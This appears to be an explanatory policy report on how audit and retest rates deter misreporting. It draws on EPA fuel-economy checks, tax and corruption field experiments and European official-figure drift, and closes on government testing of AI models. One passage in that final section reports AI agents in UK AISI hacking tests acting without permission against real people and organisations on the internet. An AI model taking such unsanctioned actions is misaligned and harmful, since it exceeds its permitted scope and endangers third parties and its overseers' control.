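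Caltech also describes a study by Kim Border and Joel Sobel, who looked for the most efficient tax system. In their solution, the chance of an audit falls gradually as reported income rises, and people found truthful in an audit get a rebate. The rebate lowers the audit rate needed to keep people honest. If the penalty is four times the gain from cheating and the rebate equals that gain, the rate falls from 20 percent to about 17 percent. Border doubted that lawmakers would ever accept rebates, partly because honest people who weren't audited would get nothing.

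Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study a case closer to fuel economy, where everyone wants to report a high value and the inspector can check only a fixed number of people. Their best plan also sets a cut-off and randomly audits people who report above it.

These plans all assume that the inspector can impose a penalty. Choosing vehicles more cleverly can't make up for the lack of one.

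### Watching past offenders more closely

An inspector can also choose companies by their record. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed a model of this kind to explain a puzzle about pollution rules. According to *Regulatory dealing*, EPA rarely pursued the violations it observed, and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms complied a significant part of the time. In Harrington's model, the regulator keeps two groups of firms, inspects one more often, and moves firms between the groups according to what its inspections find.

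In a hypothetical version for fuel economy, a company gains $10 million a year by overstating and pays a $15 million fine if EPA retests it, because a retest always exposes overstatement. Each year, ordinary companies have a 5 percent chance of a retest, and companies on a watch list have a 40 percent chance. Exposure puts a company on the list, and each clean retest has a one-in-four chance of taking it off.

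Overstating is profitable in both groups, bringing in an average of $9.25 million a year in the ordinary group and $4 million on the watch list. But a company that always overstates ends up on the list for good and earns $4 million a year. A company that is honest whenever it is on the list alternates between about ten years there and about twenty in the ordinary group. It averages about $6.2 million a year, so it earns more by being honest a third of the time than by always overstating. EPA's average retest rate in this case is about 17 percent. If EPA retested every company at that rate, the expected fine would be $2.5 million a year against a gain of $10 million, and no company would have a financial reason to be honest.

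The extra honesty comes from the prospect of leaving the list, which may be many years away. If the company values money a year from now at 10 percent less than money today, staying dishonest while on the list is worth $40 million, and becoming honest is worth only about $35 million.

In a laboratory experiment, Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, had participants move between two inspection groups and also found that compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts.

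*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) presents a cheaper form of targeting, in which the regulator moves firms onto the watch list at random and takes them off only after a clean inspection. This saves money because the regulator doesn't have to catch a firm breaking the rules before listing it.

### One hundred audits among 700 reports

To compare the plans, suppose EPA receives 700 reported figures and can retest 100 of them, and that a retest always exposes a false figure. Two hundred of the figures are conspicuous, for example because the car is near a tax threshold, and 20 percent of these are false. The other 500 are ordinary, and 4 percent of these are false. That makes 40 false figures in the conspicuous group and 20 in the ordinary one.

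If companies don't react to EPA's choice of what to retest, EPA should use all its retests on the conspicuous group, where a retest is five times as likely to find a problem.

Now suppose companies learn the odds of a retest. A false figure earns a company $10 million in the conspicuous group and $2 million in the ordinary one. A company that is caught loses that gain and pays a $30 million penalty. Overstating then stops being profitable when the chance of a retest reaches 25 percent in the conspicuous group (10 divided by 40) and about 6 percent in the ordinary group (2 divided by 32). Suppose also that a quarter of the reports in each group come from companies that overstate whenever it is profitable, and the rest come from companies that are always honest.

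| Plan | Chance of a retest, conspicuous | Chance of a retest, ordinary | False figures caught before companies react | False figures after companies learn the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | 14% | 14% | About 9 of 60 | 50, all conspicuous |
| All targeted | 50% | 0% | 20 of 60 | 125, all ordinary |
| Mixed (60 targeted, 40 ordinary) | 30% | 8% | About 14 of 60 | 0 |

The targeted plan goes from best to worst. It uses twice as many retests as it needs to deter the conspicuous group and gives the ordinary group no reason to be honest. The random plan has the opposite fault. The mixed plan retests each group at just above the rate needed to deter overstatement, with 18 of its 100 retests left over.

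The mixed plan also catches nobody once companies have adjusted to it. An agency that judged its laboratory by how many false figures it found would conclude that the 40 ordinary retests were a waste and move them to the conspicuous group. Companies in the ordinary group would then start to overstate their fuel economy.

The result depends heavily on how reliably a retest exposes false figures. If it exposes only half of them, EPA must retest 50 percent of the conspicuous group and 12.5 percent of the ordinary group to deter overstatement in both, about 163 vehicles in all. With only 100 retests, EPA can deter either the 125 potential false figures in the ordinary group, using 63 retests, or the 50 in the conspicuous group, using all 100, but not both. Those in the conspicuous group are worth twice as much in total ($500 million against $250 million).

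### Random retests as a measurement

Random retests also show how common misreporting is. Suppose EPA retests 100 vehicles drawn at random and finds no false figures. If 3 percent of all figures were false, a sample of 100 would contain none slightly less than 5 percent of the time, so EPA could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 percent. For other sample sizes with no false figures, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of retests, or about 6 percent for 50 retests. This shortcut is less exact for small samples. With 10 retests it gives 30 percent, while the actual limit is about 26 percent.

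If 100 vehicles chosen for their conspicuous figures all passed a retest, the result would give no such limit for the industry. It would show only that conspicuous figures are usually right, and the ordinary ones could all be false. Likewise, a high failure rate among suspicious vehicles would not show how often the rest fail.

EPA can estimate the overall rate of false figures even if some vehicles are more likely to be retested than others, as long as it knows each vehicle's odds of selection and none is zero. Suppose that under the mixed plan it randomly picks 60 of the 200 conspicuous vehicles and 40 of the 500 ordinary ones, and finds 12 false figures in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw failure rate is 14 percent. Weighting each group by its size gives 20 percent of 200 plus 5 percent of 500, or an estimated 65 false figures among all 700 vehicles, which is about 9 percent.

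The limit covers only errors that a retest can expose. If a retest exposes 40 percent of overstatements, about the share in the earlier road-load example, 100 clean retests are consistent with a misreporting rate of up to 7.4 percent. The same retests are consistent with almost any rate of road-load errors. To measure that rate, EPA would have to run its own road-load tests on randomly chosen production cars.

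Tax researchers have dealt with the same problem. *An econometric analysis of income tax evasion and its detection* (Feinstein, 1991) uses one equation for how much people evade and another for the fraction that auditors detect. Its data came from random audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). According to Caltech's 1986 account, the IRS ran 50,000 of these every two or three years and checked each return line by line.

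The IRS used the results of its random audits to build a secret score, which it applied to all other returns to decide which to audit. Without random audits, it would have known only about the kinds of evasion it already suspected. EPA also needs random checks to guide its targeting, as Volkswagen's diesels showed. If EPA had randomly selected some cars for tests on altered driving cycles, it could have found the software that cheated emissions tests without first suspecting those diesels.

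### EPA's triggers by the same standard

The five conditions that EPA published in 1999 form a fairly open cut-off rule. EPA promised manufacturers guidance on the conditions, so a company could find out roughly where the cut-off was. EPA also kept random selection available through its own "random or other" tests.

The three fuel economy conditions cover the cases where a company would gain most from overstatement, and a company that evades one condition may trigger another. For example, a company with a car just below a gas guzzler tax threshold could avoid counting as close by reporting a figure well above it, but that figure might then count as higher than expected.

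The conditions for a second test miss modest overstatements, especially on cars with worse fuel economy than they should have. A car whose claimed figure would lead its class gets a second test, but a car that a false figure puts in second place does not.

A small overstatement can also be worth as much as a large one, because sticker values are rounded to whole numbers. A car with a true combined value of 30.4 mpg gets a sticker of 30, but overstating that value by 1 percent gives 30.7 and a sticker of 31. On the assumptions used earlier, that extra mile per gallon is worth up to $240 per car. No published condition covers this case. EPA could look for it the way Di Gregorio and colleagues looked for evasion, by checking whether a company's unrounded values cluster just above .5. Honest values should be spread fairly evenly between whole numbers, so about a fifth of them should fall between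 .5 and .7. A company with half of its values in that range would deserve more retests.

Unless EPA chose to test the car itself, the conditions led only to a repeat test in the manufacturer's own laboratory, where a company can usually reproduce a deliberately false result. A guaranteed retest there deters less than a small chance of one at EPA's laboratory in Ann Arbor, and the current rule no longer requires even the manufacturer's retest when a city or highway figure is surprising.

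The published conditions for retesting give little weight to past behaviour. An earlier failure of an emission standard leads to a second test, but it counts against that version of the vehicle, not the company. None of the conditions raises the retest rate for a manufacturer that has had to correct its stickers, although EPA may retest such manufacturers more often informally.

So deterrence depends mostly on EPA's own retests, and for an ordinary-looking car, on the random ones. In the earlier example of 150 retests among 1,000 vehicles, an ordinary car had a 6 percent chance of a retest if EPA drew 50 at random, and about 1 percent if it drew 10. Even if retests always caught overstatement, the penalty needed to deter it would be 15 times the gain in the first case and 79 times in the second. A single retest catches a 2 percent overstatement about a quarter of the time, so deterring one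 with 50 random retests would require a penalty of about 63 times the gain.

Random retests probably do little to deter a company from slightly inflating one ordinary figure. They do more to deter a company that inflates many, because EPA can average the results for several of its cars. They would also let EPA estimate how common overstatement is. Publishing that estimate and the number of random retests each year would not weaken deterrence, since companies still wouldn't know which of their cars EPA would retest next.

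## What field studies show about audit rates

The best evidence on what a higher audit rate does comes from outside the car industry. Researchers have worked with governments to check some villages, factories or taxpayers more often than others, choosing them by lottery. Governments normally check whoever looks suspicious, so without a lottery, the places with the most audits would tend to show the most cheating.

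### Indonesian roads: from 4 percent to certainty

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national programme and built the road itself. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4 percent of such projects. Olken randomly picked subdistricts containing 283 of the villages, and officials there learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come. He picked whole subdistricts because officials in neighbouring villages talk, so a village next to an audited one might also expect a visit.

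To measure theft, Olken needed an estimate of each road's cost independent of both the villages and the auditors. After construction, engineers dug ten small pits in each road to estimate how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken counted reported spending as missing if these estimates could not account for it. Some sand blows off the truck even in an honest project, so the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses of material.

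| What the engineers measured | Missing with the usual 4% audit rate | Missing with a certain audit | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road only | 27.7% | 19.2% | 8.5 points | 0.058 |
| Road plus culverts, retaining walls and similar work | 29.1% | 19.9% | 9.1 points | 0.034 |

The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if audits had no effect. An alternative calculation that compares villages only within the same district and programme year cuts the estimated effect for the road alone to 4.8 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The estimated effect on the wider measure stays at 9 points.

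The audit rate rose 25-fold and theft fell by about 30 percent. About a fifth of the money still went missing in villages that knew auditors were coming, because an audit did not guarantee that thieves would be caught and punished. The auditors reported problems in 90 percent of the villages, but these were mostly about paperwork, such as incomplete receipts or a purchase without proper tenders. They seldom, if ever, had enough evidence to prosecute anyone. Their reports were informative, since villages with better paperwork scores had less money missing, but a missing receipt does not prove who took the cash.

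The main penalty was social. Auditors read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and a village head who looked corrupt could lose the next election. Where the head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending to about 6 percent. This estimate uses only some of the villages, so it is less certain than the main result. It does fit the deterrence condition, in which the penalty matters as much as the chance of exposure.

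Officials also seem to have moved to forms of corruption that the auditors did not examine. Auditors did not ask who got the paid jobs on the road, and relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to have one in audited villages than in other villages, against an average of 30 percent for all households. Olken leans towards reading the extra hiring as nepotism, though he allows that officials under scrutiny may have hired relatives because they trusted them to work hard. Officials stole by inflating quantities, while reporting prices close to the true ones. An auditor can compare the price of gravel with what other buyers pay, but has to dig to find out how much gravel is in a road. Carmakers can similarly inflate a laboratory result, which EPA can repeat, or understate road load, which EPA usually takes as given.

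The threat of an audit accounted for most of the reduction in missing spending. The amount missing hardly differed between villages that auditors visited during construction and villages they visited only after the engineers had finished measuring.

### The curve between 4 and 100 percent

EPA's 15 percent rate lies between the two audit rates Olken tested, so his experiment does not show how much theft that rate would prevent. If missing spending falls linearly as the audit rate rises, going from 15 to 30 percent would reduce it by only 1.3 percentage points. Olken thought the first increases in the audit rate might instead have the largest effect, so that a rate of 25 or 50 percent would achieve most of the benefit, but he did not test this.

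The value of an audit depends heavily on the shape of the curve relating theft to the audit rate. Each audit cost $335, and auditing every village cut theft by about $468 per village. Raising the rate from 4 to 25 percent would cost about $70 per village. It would save about $100 if theft fell in a straight line as the rate rose, and about $370 if it achieved four fifths of the full effect. An agency with a small budget should therefore care more about the shape of this curve than about the effect of auditing everyone.

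Olken also warns that this was a single round of audits. Over several years, village officials might get to know their auditors and find it easier to bribe them, so he suggests the government might rotate auditors often. EPA deals with the same few dozen carmakers every year. Bribery is less of a worry there, but repeated contact also lets a company learn what the laboratory checks.

### Checks by the people who lose money

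Some of the Javanese villages also tried a cheaper kind of monitoring, in which ordinary residents received invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but missing spending fell by only 2 or 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

The invitations reduced theft of wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, because workers at the meetings could demand their own pay. Theft of materials did not change. Everybody in the village loses a little when the road has too few rocks, but nobody loses enough to complain. A buyer whose car falls 1 mpg short of its sticker is in much the same position, which is one reason not to rely on owners to expose small overstatements.

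Another group of villages received anonymous comment forms along with the invitations. The forms cut missing spending by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when schools handed them out, although the effect was not statistically significant in every version of the calculation. They had no measurable effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out, apparently because the heads gave them to people who already approved of the project.

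### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a change closer to one that EPA might consider. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants.

Plants in the group were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking pollution standards, according to an earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014). The programme therefore succeeded by the measures that agencies usually publish. But the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, and the plants complied only slightly better than before.

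Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. It also reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, so a random visit to an ordinary plant seldom led to one. In the 2014 version of the paper, they estimate that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a plant about half as much as a normal one. In a simulation, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, though that ratio depends on their model of how plants and the regulator behave. The regulator also had poor information about pollution, and they conclude that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

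The small penalties in Gujarat limit what this result shows about random retests, which theory recommends for keeping ordinary reports honest. The theory assumes that an ordinary offender who is caught faces a substantial penalty. Doubling the chance of a small penalty leaves the expected penalty small. The experiment also added random visits to the regulator's own targeted ones, so it did not show what would happen if the regulator stopped visiting ordinary plants altogether.

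EPA is in a similar position. A carmaker with a modest overstatement mostly risks a corrected number, so doubling the random retests would probably change its behaviour little. But unlike a chimney inspection, which does not itself reduce pollution, a retest corrects a laboratory error even if the company has nothing to fear.

### Audits and warning letters in Denmark

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, selected a representative sample of more than 40,000 individual Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately left the other half unaudited. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to a random selection of people in both groups. This design let the researchers measure the effect of having been audited separately from the effect of expecting an audit.

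Audits and letters warning of possible audits both made taxpayers more honest, according to *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, an NBER working paper by Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010). Taxpayers who had been audited declared substantially more self-reported income the following year. The letters also raised reported income, and by more when they stated a higher probability of an audit. A letter costs far less than an audit, and the paper describes the extra revenue from announcing high probabilities as substantial.

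Denmark's low overall rate of tax evasion is a poor guide to how honest carmakers are. NBER's summary attributes that rate less to moral reluctance to cheat than to the income reports that employers and others send to the tax authority. EPA has no such second source of information about a new car.

The results suggest that EPA should state clearly what its 15 percent is a share of. But a clear statement would probably affect a large carmaker less than letters affected Danish taxpayers, because the carmaker can already estimate the rate from its own retests.

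### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat also relied on private auditors, whom the plants chose and paid, so an auditor who reported high emissions risked losing the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard, although the true emissions were typically higher. A regulator reading these reports would have thought that most plants were barely complying.

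A two-year experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, so that they benefited from reporting accurately. Auditors reported more truthfully and falsely described a much smaller share of plants as compliant. The plants then cut their pollution. More honest reports don't necessarily lead to cleaner factories, but here they apparently did, presumably because a plant could no longer count on a false report to keep the regulator away.

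The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the new payment arrangements alone. It also introduced checks on the auditors, and without them an auditor on a fixed fee might have saved effort by making up the numbers. The old system was so corrupt that almost any reform could have improved it. Changing who pays would presumably do less for laboratories that already report honestly.

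Doubling the regulator's inspections barely helped in one Gujarat experiment, while changing the auditors' incentives helped a good deal in the other. The two experiments measured different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Europe's official figures drift away from the road

There is also non-experimental evidence from Europe on fuel economy itself. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares the fuel that each type of car used on the road with its official laboratory figure. The data come from a Dutch company that supplies fuel cards, mostly to people who drive a company car. At each fill-up, the card recorded the litres bought and the driver typed in the odometer reading. Excluding unreliable entries, the data cover 24 million fill-ups by 266,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015.

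Cars released in 1998 used about 12 percent more fuel on the road than their official figures, and those released in 2014 used almost 55 percent more. In American terms, a car that got 40 mpg on the road would have had an official figure of about 45 mpg in 1998 and 62 mpg in 2014.

The gap began to widen quickly when governments started using the official figures in regulation. The European Union announced a carbon dioxide standard for new cars in 2007, made it law in 2009 and phased in enforcement from 2012 to 2015. If carmakers had left their fleets unchanged, the average fine would have been €1,250 per car. France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands also tied their car taxes to the official figures between 2008 and 2010. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the improvement in official fuel economy since these policies began was false.

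Some of the gap has innocent causes, because laboratory driving is gentler than real driving and company-car drivers may accelerate hard. The study therefore relies on how the gap changed. The gap still grew by 34 to 46 percentage points after adjustment for the car model, the distance driven, the month and, in one version, the age of the car. It grew for all ten makes compared, and the gap was largest for Renault, Toyota and Ford.

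The differences between models did not grow along with the average. If companies had inflated the figures for only a few of their cars, those cars would have differed more from the others, but the figures seem to have shifted across the whole range. Averaging repeat tests of several cars helps a regulator most when the shift is this broad, provided that the repeat tests can detect how the figures were inflated.

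An ordinary repeat of the test could not catch some of the methods used in Europe. Carmakers taped over the test car's seams, removed its side mirrors and overinflated its tyres before the coast-down test, which measures air and tyre resistance by how quickly a rolling car slows. This is the European version of the road-load problem. Companies could also tune an engine to the exact speeds and accelerations of the test cycle.

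Carmakers paid outside laboratories to run the European tests. This arrangement was nominally more independent than the US system, but it did not stop the drift. Reynaert and Sallee note that US law is much more explicit about the test vehicle and the procedure. This gives a laboratory less room to favor its customer.

### When buyers gain from false figures

Reynaert and Sallee also simulated how gaming affects car buyers in the European market. A binding standard makes cars more expensive to build or forces companies to sell a less popular mix. A company that games the test avoids some of this cost and passes part of the saving on in lower prices. In the simulations, this benefit to buyers outweighed the harm from choosing a car on false information. The published article, Reynaert and Sallee (2021), reports the same result over a wide range of assumptions. The result leaves out the extra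 carbon dioxide, which harms everyone.

Without a standard, gaming the test only makes a car look more efficient than it is, so the company can charge more for it and buyers lose. US law has moved towards having no standard by ending the fleet-average fines and the greenhouse gas standards. If the simulations apply to the United States, American buyers now have more to lose from an overstated fuel economy label than they did a few years ago.

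However, the simulations suggest that a single company that games while its competitors stay honest gains only about a third as much without a standard as with one. The earlier estimate for an assumed American car fell by a similar proportion.

### Europe's minimum number of market checks

Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, requires each member state to check vehicles already on the market. Each year, a state must make at least one check for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there the year before, and at least five in total. Only some of these checks have to be emission tests. The rule would require 350 checks a year in a market of 14 million vehicles, roughly the number that manufacturers produced for the United States in model year 2008.

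That is more than twice EPA's target of 150 retests. The European minimum depends on car sales, so a carmaker that offers twice as many versions without selling more cars faces no extra checks. EPA sets its own target, so it broke no law when it fell far short in 2020.

European market checks also differ from EPA's confirmatory tests in timing. They come after approval and use vehicles already on sale, so a manufacturer cannot skew the result with a specially prepared prototype. EPA usually runs its confirmatory test before approval, when a wrong figure has done little damage, but on a car the manufacturer supplies. EPA's tests of cars borrowed from owners are closer to the European check.

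The two systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show that the difference in checking caused the difference in honesty.

| | Europe, 2007 to 2014 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the original test | Outside laboratories paid by the carmaker | Usually the carmaker |
| Rules on preparing the test car | Loose | More explicit |
| Official figure for buyers | Laboratory result | Laboratory result, lowered to allow for real driving |
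| Who enforced the rules | National authorities | One federal agency |
| Reward for a better figure | Rose sharply as new standards and taxes came in | Fleet-average rules had existed for decades |

A presentation by Reynaert lists national enforcement of EU-wide rules among the features of the European car market. This may matter a good deal, because a country with a large car industry bears the full cost of being strict with its own manufacturers, while the benefits spread across the continent.

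Even the size of the gap is hard to compare between the United States and Europe. The assumed American car from earlier has a laboratory average of 40.5 mpg, which is 35 percent above its sticker value of 30 mpg. American stickers would therefore be much closer to real-world fuel economy than European laboratory figures, even if carmakers on both continents were equally honest.

A before-and-after comparison within Europe has problems too, because Europe began replacing its old laboratory cycle with a more demanding one in 2017, before the minimum took effect, and the Volkswagen scandal had already made regulators more suspicious. The earlier growth of the gap can't be traced to a single cause either. Reynaert and Sallee point out that the standard was announced years before it was fully binding and put similar pressure on all carmakers, so there was no sudden change to study and no unaffected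 company to use as a comparison.

In principle, the seven months in 2020 when EPA's laboratory tested no vehicles offer a cleaner comparison. If the risk of a retest deters overstatement, cars certified in those months should fall further short of their sticker fuel economy on the road than cars certified before or after. Fuel-card records like the Dutch ones could show whether they do. The effect is probably small, though, because carmakers did not know how long the closure would last, and much else about 2020 was unusual.

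### A higher rate, a better check or a different payer

Doubling EPA's retest rate would help least with understated road loads. It would cut the penalty needed for deterrence from about 332 times the gain to about 166 times, still far more than EPA could expect to impose.

EPA could keep its 150 retests and also measure the road load of a quarter of those cars, about 38 a year. If those measurements exposed three in four understatements (an assumed figure), the overall detection probability would rise from 2 to about 20 percent, and the multiple would fall to 32. A road-load measurement certainly costs more than a run on the rollers, but it would have to cost several times as much as a complete retest before doubling the retest rate became better value. The Indonesian audits, which mostly found faulty paperwork, had the same weakness as a standard retest.

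Changing who pays could help most with the original road-load figure. EPA might choose the test track and pay it from a common fund that all carmakers contribute to in proportion to their sales. Europe's experience suggests that an outside laboratory is no improvement if the carmaker still hires it. The Gujarat reform also included checks on the auditors' work, so EPA would still need to repeat some of the track's measurements. But it would be checking a few laboratories with little reason to cheat, so it could do far fewer repeats than it needs to cover hundreds of vehicles.

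EPA could also measure the outcome without relying on the people being checked, which is what made the Indonesian and Dutch studies possible. Fuel-card data could show each year how far every manufacturer's cars fall short of their laboratory figures. Drivers differ too much for this data to prove that a single model's figure is overstated by 2 percent. But Europe's gap grew by about 5 percentage points a year between 2008 and 2010, and a regulator that looked at such data every year would have noticed it long before it reached 55 percent.

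## Who repeats AI developers' evaluations today

EPA can order a manufacturer to bring a test vehicle to Ann Arbor, where it measures the car's fuel economy by the same method the manufacturer used. Governments test AI models differently. The European Commission's AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a small centre inside the US Department of Commerce do much of this testing.

| Body | How it gets access to models | Tests it runs |
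|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | By agreement with each developer | Mostly its own |
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | By agreement with each developer | Its own, some of them built with partners |
| EU AI Office | By law, since August 2026 | Whatever it needs to check compliance or investigate a serious risk |

### The UK AI Security Institute

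Britain set up AISI in November 2023. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and that only new legislation could give it that power. AISI relies on the goodwill of developers, some of whom have signed formal agreements with it.

Voluntary access can be extensive. In 2025 AISI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it is harder to force the company's engineers to explain how to get the best performance from it. But because access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes AISI's findings can decline to submit its next model.

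AISI's list of its publications up to 26 October 2026 includes evaluations of eight named OpenAI and Anthropic models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. AISI tested at least two of the eight jointly with the US centre before release. It has also tested open-weight Chinese models such as Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so a government needs no permission to test them.

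AISI's access to other models has depended on politics as well as on the companies. In April 2026 it was the only government organisation outside the US to receive Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from the public because of its hacking ability, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

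By September, Anthropic had kept a later version, Mythos 5.1, out of AISI's pre-release testing, although AISI had tested Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The White House then asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

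EPA's laboratory stopped testing for much longer in 2020, but carmakers could not use the closure to refuse a later test. AISI has no right to require a test, so its sampling rate for a given developer can fall to zero if the developer chooses or a foreign government requests it.

Unlike fuel economy tests, AI evaluations can also endanger people outside the laboratory, which gives developers a legitimate reason to be careful about them. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of the runs an AI agent acted without permission against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI identified no real-world harm, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest, in configurations that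 neither company sells, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. Anthropic afterwards paused some external hacking evaluations.

The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but has not ruled out a law on pre-release testing. AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers.

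### The US centre

CAISSI, called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

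NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and renegotiated the earlier two agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) notes that the agreements cover evaluations before public release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware.

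The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a separate process for models with strong hacking abilities. It directed security agencies to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as creating a mandatory licence.

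Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models cross the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official both sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models instead. Because of secrecy, if the NSA found that a developer's published score was wrong, the developer might learn of it, but customers and other governments probably would not.

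CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and had no permanent director in November 2026, according to an Associated Press story in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that this could make the centre soften its findings to please the industry, while others think it could bring more prominence and funding.

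By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. A developer has less to fear from a replication that contradicts its results if that replication stays unpublished.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the only one of the three with a legal right to test. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows it to evaluate a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks, when the developer has not supplied enough information to judge compliance with the Act. It may also evaluate the most capable models to investigate "systemic risks", particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation.

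Article 101 backs this up with fines of up to 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined for refusing access, or for giving incorrect or misleading information in reply to a formal request. For example, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. EPA's fuel economy rule, by contrast, prescribes no fine.

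The probability of a check is harder to judge. The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of evaluations, unlike the EU's vehicle rules, which set one for market checks. Selection under Article 92 is also mostly targeted, because the AI Office acts on a gap in the information or a concern about risk. A developer whose report looked complete and ordinary would have little reason to expect a test. The Act's duties generally apply to models that companies put on the European market, so a check will often come after release.

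The Commission has been able to enforce these powers only since August 2026, so the AI Office has no testing record comparable to AISI's.

### Audits and pledges

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits of AI developers from 2028, and California adopted its own laws on AI auditing in 2026. An earlier California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk. These disclosures could help anyone who wants to count replications.

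An audit may not include a replication, because an auditor can confirm that a company kept its records and followed its own safety policy without running the model. The Indonesian auditors mostly found faulty paperwork, and an AI auditor who checks only documents could likewise miss a well-documented but badly run evaluation.

In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, and by November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

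Earlier that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the developer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded evaluator can see whether the company ran a test five times and reported one result, or gave up on a difficult task after an hour, which a replication cannot show. EPA's enforcement officers can likewise enter a carmaker's laboratory and watch its tests. But an AI company decides how much outside evaluators see and can end their work, according to the Associated Press story on CAISSI. That gives the company leverage over its evaluators, as plants in Gujarat had over the auditors they paid.

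### New tests instead of repeats

Since 2024, AISI has described its job as designing and running its own evaluations. No entry on its publications list describes a repeat of a developer's test.

A good reason to prefer new tests is that models learn from the internet, so a widely shared set of questions may measure memory instead of ability. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with CAISSI, stays out of circulation for this reason, as a Scale executive explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. EPA runs special tests on altered driving cycles for a similar reason.

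A new test, however, provides little evidence of whether a developer's published figure is accurate. If EPA drove a car up a mountain and got 25 mpg, it would learn something about the car but could not conclude that the sticker's 30 mpg was false.

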